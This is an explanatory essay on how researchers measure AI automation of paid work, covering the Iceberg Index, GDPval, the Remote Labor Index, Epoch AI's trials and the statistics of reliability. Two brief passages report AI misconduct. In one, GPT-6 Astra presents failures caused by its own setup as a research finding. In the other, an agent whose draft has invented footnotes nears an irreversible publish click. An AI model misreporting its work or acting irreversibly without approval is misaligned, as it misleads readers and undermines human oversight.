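*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) starts from AI products that already exist. The MIT-led project catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools from sources such as Zapier, a platform for automating office workflows. A language model read each tool's description and inferred which skills in a US government taxonomy the tool could perform. The researchers gave the model human-labelled examples from 600 occupations, kept another 300 occupations for checking, and reviewed the matches by hand. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use some existing tool to perform it. The index weights each skill by its importance in an occupation, and each occupation by its wages and number of workers.

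The result is 11.7% of the US wage bill. The paper gives this as about $1.2 trillion, although 11.7% of its own $9.4 trillion total is $1.1 trillion. The title refers to the contrast with technology jobs, where AI use is most visible but the same method finds exposure worth only 2.2% of the wage bill.

These are wages paid for skills that AI tools match, and employers may well go on paying them. Suppose an insurance clerk earns $50,000 a year, and an AI tool matches skills that make up 20% of the job. The clerk adds $10,000 to the total, even if the employer has never heard of the tool or the clerk would use it to handle more claims for the same pay. Chopra and colleagues say the index doesn't predict job losses or the pace of adoption. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows which places are at risk but not when an earthquake will happen. Forecasting job losses would also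 require estimating how many firms will buy the tools, what they will do with the time saved, and how much more work customers will order if it gets cheaper.

The 11.7% figure could also be too high or too low as a measure of what AI can do. The paper calls it a maximum, because a skill counts in every occupation once AI has shown it in one. It also calls the index conservative, because the index covers only tools already in production. The first choice makes the figure too high and the second makes it too low, but the paper doesn't measure either error. A tool's description is also weak evidence that the tool works well.

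The paper's two validation tests don't resolve this. The first shows that 85% of common career moves are between occupations with similar skill profiles, which supports the skill profiles but doesn't involve AI. The second sorts states into three tiers and finds that 69% are in the same tier for Claude use as for exposure in technology jobs. This supports the 2.2% figure but provides little evidence about the other 11.7%.

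### Old ratings and bare descriptions

Ratings go out of date as models improve. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the 2023 instructions describe a model that can read only 2,000 words, yet researchers still use the resulting scores to study employment in 2026. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* compared older and newer models as raters and found that the older ones gave scores about 0.1 lower on average.

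Rating the tasks again with a newer model is easy, but it changes the rater as well as the AI being rated. If the new score is higher, AI may have improved, or the new rater may give higher scores for the same ability. Mouchel and colleagues' revisions show how hard it is to tell which. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, which could reflect better AI. But the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and AI hasn't become worse at transcription since 2023. The new index used different models, instructions and background material, and it also adjusted the scores to fit observed use of Claude. To measure progress, researchers would have to keep the rater and the instructions fixed and change only the description of the AI system.

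The other weakness is that raters see only a one-sentence description of the work. O*NET describes both a casino cashier cashing checks and an online merchant emailing order confirmations as "execute sales or other financial transactions". Eloundou and colleagues' human annotators mostly didn't know which occupation they were rating, and the researchers acknowledge that people who do the jobs would be better judges.

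A bare task statement can make AI look much more useful than a fuller account of the job does. Mouchel and colleagues had their seven models rate every task twice. The second time, the models also received news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and instructions to break the task into steps and base the label on the step that takes up most of the time. The average score fell from 0.47 to 0.31, and the number of workers in occupations above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million. The experiment can't show which addition made the difference, or that the lower figure is the right one.

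An extreme case is a rating that depends on keywords. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) lower a task's score if its description contains words that suggest personal contact or legal responsibility. Assigning patients to "diagnosis-related groups", a coding job done in software, loses 30% because part of the word "diagnosis" is a keyword. Consulting with clients to resolve problems after a sale loses nothing, although it involves personal contact. Gupta and Kumar report that their keywords miss some tasks of this kind, and they tested a wider set of phrases to find more of them.

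### The case for rating anyway

Defenders of the method can accept most of these criticisms and reply that no other method covers the whole economy at a low cost. Gan's ratings needed one model and two sets of instructions. Mouchel and colleagues collected about 263,000 ratings with models that can each run on a single graphics processor. The public part of GDPval, by comparison, has 220 tasks, and a professional had to write each one. Ratings can also cover work for which nobody has tried AI yet. They have some relation to later use, since 97% of the tasks that Anthropic (2026) observed people doing with Claude were ones Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed.

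The case for using expert ratings to compare occupations is good, because raters who disagree about how exposed economists are to AI will still agree that translators are more exposed than roofers. Combining several sets of ratings can help further. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which a combination of exposure scores predicted unemployment risk much better than any single score. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* takes a similar view of the scores' value, but warns that nobody can yet check them against outcomes. The case is weaker when the absolute number matters, as it does when economists such as Daron Acemoglu use exposure shares to estimate how much AI will raise productivity.

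Researchers could correct the absolute number by testing a sample of tasks. Suppose raters say that AI can do 6,000 of 19,000 tasks. If AI passes a real test on 60 of 100 tasks drawn at random from the 6,000, the raters are probably right about roughly 3,600 of them. If it also passes on 5 of 100 drawn at random from the other 13,000, the raters have missed about 650. The corrected count is 4,250, or 22% of the list instead of 32%. The ratings are still useful because they show where successes are likely to be, but the count is now estimated from the results of 200 tests.

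## Counting by testing models on samples of paid work

To test an AI on a task, someone gives it the files and instructions a worker would get, and a judge examines the result. Testing is much slower than rating, so researchers test a sample of tasks rather than all of O*NET's 19,000 or so task statements. Two such samples came out in the autumn of 2025. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model's work was at least as good as an expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

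### How OpenAI built GDPval

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify each task as digital or not. This produced a list of 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

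People who work in these occupations wrote the tasks. These writers needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and they had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises some of the public tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to quote a price to a customer, using a price spreadsheet and standards that the manager must look up on the web. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim.

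The experts matched their requests to O*NET's tasks so that the set would cover most of the work in each occupation. Other experts then reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published five per occupation, or 220, and the main results come from these. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

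Each GDPval request contains everything needed to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. If GDPval had a task about the human resources employee who needs service dates after a merger, the AI would receive the relevant documents at the start, although finding them is most of the job. When the researchers removed some of the context from the requests in a separate experiment, the models did worse.

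### Blind comparison with an expert

The graders were also professionals in the relevant occupation. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they ranked from best to worst. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model tried each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task and 1,980 overall. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

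Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first of seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. This figure is an average over comparisons, so it isn't the share of tasks that the model can do reliably. The same is true of the mean of Gan's end-to-end scores.

Claude did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and then didn't provide it. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to check its work and look at its files as images. The share of runs in which it inspected its deliverables rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The model was the same,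 so part of any score depends on the instructions the model is given.

### Later results and the change to Elo ratings

By February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. GPT-5.2 Pro achieved it by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between the two is three points if ties count and ten if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the expert's work.

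The test may also be getting slightly easier as it ages. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. Even if hindsight turned all of these tasks from losses into wins, the score would rise by only about five points.

Newer models often have no such percentage. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. An AI judge compares two models' outputs with each other, and the firm turns the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted probability that A beats B is:

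P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A's Elo rating is 100 points higher than model B's, A should win about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in A's favor. These predictions depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of them. Elo ratings can therefore rank models but can't show how many tasks any of them can do. If A is 100 points ahead of B, both might fail nearly every task or do nearly every task well.

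Elo ratings can be converted into a share of tasks only if the comparisons include human work. The Remote Labor Index includes it in its Elo rating, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The best agent at launch was rated 509, which implies about a 5.6% chance of matching the professional. When judges compared the two directly, the agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so the conversion is rough even with a human in the comparison.

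### How the Remote Labor Index works

While OpenAI had experts write new tasks, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly bought projects that freelancers had already finished. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They removed categories that require physical labour (such as local photography), take time to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking), or produce work that is hard to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). This left 43 categories.

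They then advertised in each category and recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for $41 on average. They kept 240 of 550 projects, covering 23 of Upwork's categories. A few dozen of the 240 came from outside the marketplace. Each project has a brief, input files and the deliverable the professional produced. One public example, which took a freelancer 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another, which took 30 hours, asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments.

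The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and the median project 11.5. The prices total $143,991, with an average of $600 per project and a median of $200. The paper gives the average as $633, which doesn't match its total. A few large projects raise both averages, since the longest took over 100 hours and the most expensive cost more than $10,000.

Three human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. It passes if a majority judge that it satisfies the brief at least as well and that a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators took 11 minutes on average, compared with over an hour for GDPval's graders. The Center for AI Safety later tried an automated judge, but it rated new models far too highly.

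The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance could account for most of this, as with the exposure labels in *GPTs are GPTs*. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree on 94% of them. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex. They also audited every deliverable that passed, which could catch bad work that evaluators had accepted but not good work they had rejected.

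### What the agents got wrong

The best agent at launch was Manus, a commercial product that combines AI models with tools. It passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five each, GPT-5 passed four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the professionals had charged for the projects that each agent completed. Manus's six were worth $1,720, only 1.2% of the total value of all the projects, so it had mostly succeeded on cheap ones. Ranking the agents by value instead of number also moves GPT-5 above Grok 4, because GPT-5's four projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's five were worth $858.

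To find out why agents failed, the researchers sorted the evaluators' written comments from about 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have more than one problem:

- Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables. Examples include childlike drawings made of simple shapes and voice-overs that sounded robotic.
- Missing parts affected 35.7%. One agent produced an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.
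- Corrupt, empty or unusable files affected 17.6%.
- Inconsistencies affected 14.8%, such as a house that changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next.

Many of these errors would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. Mazeika and colleagues say many of the failures happened because the agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. The agents succeeded mostly at audio work, image generation, report writing and coding interactive charts. For example, they could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment or make sound effects for a retro video game.

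### How precise the automation rate is

Each project is worth 0.42 percentage points, so one more success would have taken Manus from 2.5% to 2.9%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, states that there is no confidence interval for the automation rate, but it isn't hard to calculate one. Suppose the 240 projects are a random sample from a much larger set of similar projects. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n projects, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for its success rate on the larger set:

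(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For Manus, p = 0.025 and n = 240, so the interval runs from 1.2% to 5.3%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.5% to 4.5%, but it is unreliable with so few successes.

The table applies Wilson's formula to the record-setting results and some others from the same rounds of testing. The number of projects is the published rate multiplied by 240.

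| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2% to 26.4% |
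| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The November figures come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes them from the comparisons Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2. They are therefore second-hand and originate with the developer of the winning model. Scale Labs' own table stops at Fable 5.

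The rise since October 2025 is far too large to be luck. The intervals for Manus and Fable 5 don't overlap, and neither do those for Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The launch results are only weak evidence that Manus was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Manus passed six projects and Gemini passed two. In the most favourable case for Manus, its six included both of Gemini's, so the agents differed on four projects and Manus passed all four. Even then, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight, like four coin tosses all landing the same way. The newer Gemini 3 Pro's score of only 1.25%, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes as progress not following release dates, is also weak evidence. That score amounts to three projects, and older systems near the top of the launch table passed five or six.

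Hinchcliffe notes that the top score has doubled roughly every three months, but warns against projecting this forward because the score has a maximum. Two more doublings from 41.3% would take it to 165%, above the maximum of 100%.

### Why Fable 5 has two scores

The Center for AI Safety first reported a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5, which Clark (2026) repeated in *Import AI 464* in July. That figure came from an incomplete run. According to The Decoder, the US government restricted access to the model after evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects. A rate of 16.1% means Fable 5 had passed 35 of those 218. Its rate on all 240 would have been between 14.6% (35/240), if it had failed the remaining 22, and 23.8% (57/240), if it had passed them all.

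*AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the Center for AI Safety told readers the missing projects were evenly spread over fields and levels of difficulty. So there was no obvious reason to expect Fable 5 to do much better or worse on them. The current version of the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, as does Scale Labs. That matches 38 successes out of 240. If the earlier verdicts, with their 35 successes, stayed the same, Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22 projects, or 14%, close to its rate on the rest.

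### How much of the rise came from better equipment

The agents also had much better resources in July 2026 than in October 2025. At launch, each had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs, and a time limit of one hour, according to Brand and Burnham. Their computers had little of the relevant software installed. Some agents made videos with Google's Veo 3 model, so the videos had that model's weaknesses, such as errors in on-screen text.

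A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. GPT-5 passed four projects when it worked through typed commands, but only two when it used a scaffold that let it operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The difference could be due to chance, but Mazeika and colleagues also concluded that models couldn't yet make full use of a desktop.

For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the same programs that software developers use. It also let the models operate a desktop and gave them more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor for tasks that needed one, and a time limit of 24 hours. A second agent, acting as a critic, opened the files as a demanding client would and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project,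 or $150 for Fable 5.

The Center found that the critic improved results, but it didn't publish a test that separates the effect of the new equipment from that of the new models. In the table, Fable 5 passed 32 more projects than Manus and 18 more than Opus 4.8, which ran in the same scaffold with the same kind of critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget of Opus 4.8, but the Center set it that high because Fable 5 costs more per token (the unit of text that developers bill for) and would otherwise have run out of money on too many projects. Most of the 18-project difference is therefore probably due to a better model.

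The other 14 are the difference between Manus and Opus 4.8, and could come from the model, the equipment or both. An earlier upgrade seems to have had little effect. According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software than the agents at launch. It was also a newer model, but it passed only nine projects, three more than Manus.

Equipment may explain more than 14 of the 32, because a strong model may gain more from good equipment than a weak one, having more use for the extra time. With one hour and $30, Fable 5 might have left many of its 38 projects unfinished. To find out, researchers would have to run an old model in the new setup and a new model in the old one. A fair comparison of the November results with July's would also require the same scaffold and an equivalent budget. Budgets that are equal in dollars can buy different amounts of work when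 token prices change, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price per token than for the previous version.

Employers can buy better scaffolds as well as better models, so a gain from either is equally useful to them, but the score should be attributed to the whole system. Cost also matters, since a $150 budget is not far below the $200 that a human was paid for the median project. Mazeika and colleagues measure this separately with "autoflation", which is how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if the client uses an AI wherever it does acceptable work for less than the professional's price.

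### Why the two tests gave such different answers

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 took both tests in 2025, so the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% isn't due to one team testing much better models. The tests themselves differ in several ways:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them from their work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
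| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges are asked | Which deliverable is better? | Is the AI's as good, and would a client accept it? |
| Judges know which is the AI's | Not officially | Yes |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4.2% |

Both tests give the AI all the information it needs, so missing information can't explain much of the gap. But complete instructions can still leave many decisions to the worker. One project in the Remote Labor Index is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, meant to explain the company's process and build trust in the brand. The only input file is a recording of the voice-over. The agent has to choose the characters, colours, scenes and timing, and any of these can look amateurish. An agent preparing a price quote for medical equipment has far fewer choices to make once it has the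 price list.

A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, gives agents more information than they need. It has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and the agent has to find the relevant files among others from unrelated projects. The tasks take people only two hours on average, but in February 2026 the best model scored 30%. Brand and Burnham think the unrelated files make the test more realistic. These files may not explain the low score, though, because the creators also revised the tasks to defeat AI models, and an AI marks the answers against a checklist.

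GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models have been trained on most. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the work in a browser. That requirement also excluded back-end programming, which suits AI agents well. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at tasks involving images, sound and video. Project length seems to matter less than one would expect, since agents' success rates on the index don't fall as projects get longer.

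An AI succeeds on a GDPval task if the grader prefers its deliverable to the human professional's or finds the two equally good. If both deliverables are price quotes with mistakes and the AI's has fewer, the AI wins, although a customer might reject both. On the Remote Labor Index, the same quote would fail if no reasonable client would accept it. Noise in the judging also affects the two scores differently. Graders who chose between two deliverables at random would give any model a score of 50%, however bad it was. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so its scores may include some of this noise. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the AI's, which could make them stricter.

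No experiment has separated these causes, but the kind of work probably explains most of the gap. An eight-second video would lose to an eight-minute one whichever question the judge answered, and so would an empty file. If the stricter pass mark were the main cause, the evaluators' comments should describe a lot of work that was nearly good enough, but they mostly describe work that was plainly bad or incomplete. GDPval's graders could test this directly by judging whether a client would accept each of the deliverables they had already judged.

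### What the two samples can speak for

GDPval's 1,980 verdicts on Claude Opus 4.1 cover only 220 tasks, with nine verdicts on each. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval around 47.6% would be about 45% to 50%. But a model that fails at a task once will often fail at it again. If all nine verdicts on a task always agreed, there would effectively be only 220 observations, and the interval would be about 41% to 54%. The right interval lies somewhere between these two. Under the wider one, the model could match or beat the experts more than half the time on a larger set of similar tasks.

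The public set is far too small to measure performance in a single occupation. If a model succeeds on three of an occupation's five tasks, its score is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%. The overall score also gives each occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it, so it isn't an estimate of the share of working hours or wages.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, and neither team sampled its tasks at random from the work people do. GDPval's experts chose which parts of their jobs to turn into tasks. They had to pick work they could hand over in a single request, and reviewers removed tasks that seemed too quick. The results therefore apply to substantial, self-contained computer tasks in 44 occupations with large wage bills, but not to the five-minute jobs between those tasks or the meetings where people decide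 what needs doing. A test generated from O*NET's task statements could start from a wider list.

An advantage of the Remote Labor Index is that most of its projects existed before anyone thought of testing an AI on them. Their average length also matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But each freelancer had to own a suitable piece of past work, have permission to sell it, and consider about $41 a fair price. The researchers then removed projects that required talking with the client or working in a team. Their results apply to freelance projects, in 23 categories, that a stranger can do from a brief and a judge can assess on a screen.

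This restriction can matter much more than the sampling error. Suppose that projects of this kind make up 40% of all freelance work online and that Fable 5.2 can do 41.3% of them, which is 16.5% of all freelance work online. The other 60% is untested, so the model's total share could be anywhere from 16.5%, if it can do none of that work, to 76.5%, if it can do all of it. Testing another thousand projects from the same 23 categories would hardly narrow that range, but testing even a small sample from the excluded categories would narrow it.

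## Deciding when a task counts as automated

GDPval's graders decided whether an AI's work was as good as an expert's, and the evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also decided whether a client would accept it. Epoch AI has tested models on its own work against a third standard, the quality it expects from an employee. No model has met that standard yet, including Claude Fable 5.2, which passes 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

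### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In the first attempt, a trial in February 2026, AI agents tried to rebuild a website, write an article and publish another article. Anson Ho, the researcher who ran the trial for Epoch AI, counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result. The agents failed all three. A less exacting editor might have corrected the written article and accepted it, since it was readable after two rounds of comments.

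Ho allowed the comments because colleagues usually comment on his own drafts too. Strictly speaking, an article that needs about forty comments isn't automated, however good the final version is, but many people would also fail a test that required a perfect first draft.

Ho also forecast when an AI would pass. He gave the website and the publishing task a 10% chance each by the end of 2026, and the article 5%. He expected the chances to reach 50% around late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for publishing, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. He finds the article easier than the website, but he expects AI to pass the article task later, partly because good writing is hard to measure and so hard for developers to train for.

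In October 2026 Epoch AI published a larger exercise, the Epoch Automation Reports, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Six models each tried 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

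In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders marked the work against a rubric, a list of separate requirements that human employees would also have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. No task counted as automated, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

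In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but produced a chart cluttered with too much information. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

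Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the list because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find out what models still can't do, but it lowers the count. If the 11 tasks are the ones that were left, keeping the chart task would have made the result 1 out of 12, or 8%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as models master them, the count will stay near zero however good the models get, as with the open software issues that AI has yet to resolve.

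The next round came in November, when Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and none met the employee standard.

### Partial credit and whole tasks

An average score of 65%, like the mean of Gan's end-to-end scores, doesn't show how many tasks a model can do. Hong and colleagues warn that the score doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, the models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into experiments someone could run.

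The average and the count can also move at different times. The table shows an imaginary model family's scores on five tasks, each with a rubric of 20 requirements. A task counts as automated only when a model scores 100% on it.

| Task | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a standard chart | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | **100%** |
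| Clean a dataset | 50% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% | **100%** |
| Summarise a report | 45% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 90% | **100%** |
| Build a data page | 40% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Plan an experiment | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 45% | 57% | 68% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| Tasks automated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The average nearly doubles in the first year while the count stays at zero. In the next three months the average rises by only six points, but the count jumps to three. Someone who watched only the count would have seen no progress for a year and then been surprised by the jump. The count rises suddenly because several tasks were just below the pass mark at the same time. If their scores had been more spread out, the tasks would have passed one by one.

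Lowering the pass mark from 100% to 90% raises the number of tasks counted as automated at 12 months from zero to four, a bigger change than three more months of progress makes at the 100% mark. Two people could therefore test the same model on the same day and agree about every requirement, yet one could report that it automates 0% of the list and the other 80% because they used different pass marks.

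Hong and colleagues think the gap between the average share of requirements AI meets and the number of tasks it completes fully may help explain why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores suggest. Work that meets 65% of the requirements can still be useful, but a person has to find and fix each mistake. They expect the effect to grow as AI meets all the requirements on more tasks.

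Requiring full marks can be too strict, however, because some requirements on a rubric matter more than others. Suppose a chart meets 19 of its 20 requirements but has the wrong font, which someone can fix in a minute. Suppose a pilot experiment also meets 19 of 20, but its token budget is too small, so its conclusion may be wrong and somebody has to run it again. Both score 95%. A better rule might be to label some requirements as essential and count a task as automated when the output meets all of those. The percentage also depends on how finely the rubric divides the work, just as the share of tasks automated depends on how finely the task list divides it.

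Partial credit is more useful for following progress on tasks that no model can finish. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A task's move from 1 to 3 would change its rating but not the count of automated tasks. If a report gives both the count and the scores behind it, readers can see how many tasks are close to passing and can apply a different pass mark.

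### How often the output has to be right

Epoch AI removed the chart task from its list because the model gets it right "most of the time". That is good enough for some tasks but not for many others. If a model does a task correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of doing the task correctly ten times in a row. If it is correct 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

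The table gives the same calculation for other levels of reliability. The third column gives the average number of failures in a year if an office runs the task once every working day. The last column gives the number of successes in a row a tester would need to see before concluding that the model is at least this reliable. A model with exactly that reliability would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time.

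| Reliability | Ten right in a row | Failures in 250 runs | Successes needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 50 | 14 |
| 90% | 35% | 25 | 29 |
| 95% | 60% | 12.5 | 59 |
| 99% | 90% | 2.5 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.25 | 2,995 |

Few tests of real work include nearly as many attempts per task as the last column lists. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per task, so a pass would have shown that the model can do the task but not how often. The 11 failures are more informative together, because a model with an average chance of success above about 24% would fail all 11 tasks less than 5% of the time. GDPval allows three attempts, but a model that succeeds only 37% of the time will still pass all three about once in twenty. Showing 90% reliability on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks would take at least 6,380 attempts per model.

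Reliability can improve quickly on simple work. *From Simple to Impossible* (2025) tested AI agents as research assistants and found that the failure rate of Claude models on the simplest task fell from 76% to 4% in a year. At a 4% failure rate, a model has about a 66% chance of completing the task correctly ten times in a row. The researchers still conclude that even the best agents can't reliably do straightforward data collection that takes people less than a minute.

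Some measures include the required reliability in their definition. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposes the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a chosen probability of success. A model's time horizon is shorter at 80% than at 50%, so it is hard to interpret without the percentage.

The figures for ten in a row assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that an AI enters every domestic invoice correctly and every foreign one incorrectly. At a firm where 20% of invoices are foreign, the AI is right 80% of the time, but the firm could give the foreign invoices to a person. A firm with only domestic customers could rely on the AI completely. It therefore makes more sense to split the task in two and count entering domestic invoices as automated than to say that the AI fails at invoices.

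Errors can also repeat when a model tries the same task again. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a blog post by a company that sells data for training and testing AI, looks at tasks that GPT and Claude models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. In about 74% of these cases, every failed run got the same field wrong in the same way. It is therefore risky to trust an answer because two runs agree, since both may have made the same mistake. But repeated errors also make checking easier, since a person who knows which field tends to go wrong can look there first.

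### When a lower pass mark is reasonable

How reliable an AI has to be depends on the cost of checking its work and on what happens if nobody checks it. Suppose a person takes an hour to do a task, at a cost to the firm of $30, and ten minutes to check an AI's version, at a cost of $5. If the AI's version is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the average cost per task is $5 + 0.2 × $30 = $11, ignoring the price of the AI. The firm saves $19 per task, even though the AI has only an 11% chance of getting ten tasks in a row right.

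The AI has augmented the person here, since somebody still checks every output. To automate the task, the firm has to stop checking. Let p be the AI's reliability, c the cost of a check, h the cost of doing the task by hand, and L the cost of an error that nobody catches. If L is greater than h and a check catches every error, it is cheaper to stop checking when:

p > 1 − c / (L − h)

With the costs above, the firm can stop checking at 80% reliability if an uncaught error costs $55, at 90% if it costs $80, and at 99% if it costs $530. A single reliability threshold for a whole list of tasks will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

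Epoch AI's chart task probably belongs at the lenient end, because someone who knows what the chart should show can check it fairly quickly and ask for another if it isn't acceptable. Publishing an article belongs at the strict end. During Ho's trial, an agent that had filled a draft with invented footnotes moved its cursor over the publish button. One click would have irreversibly sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was alarmed and stepped in before anything was published, but an agent that needs someone to watch it hasn't automated the task.

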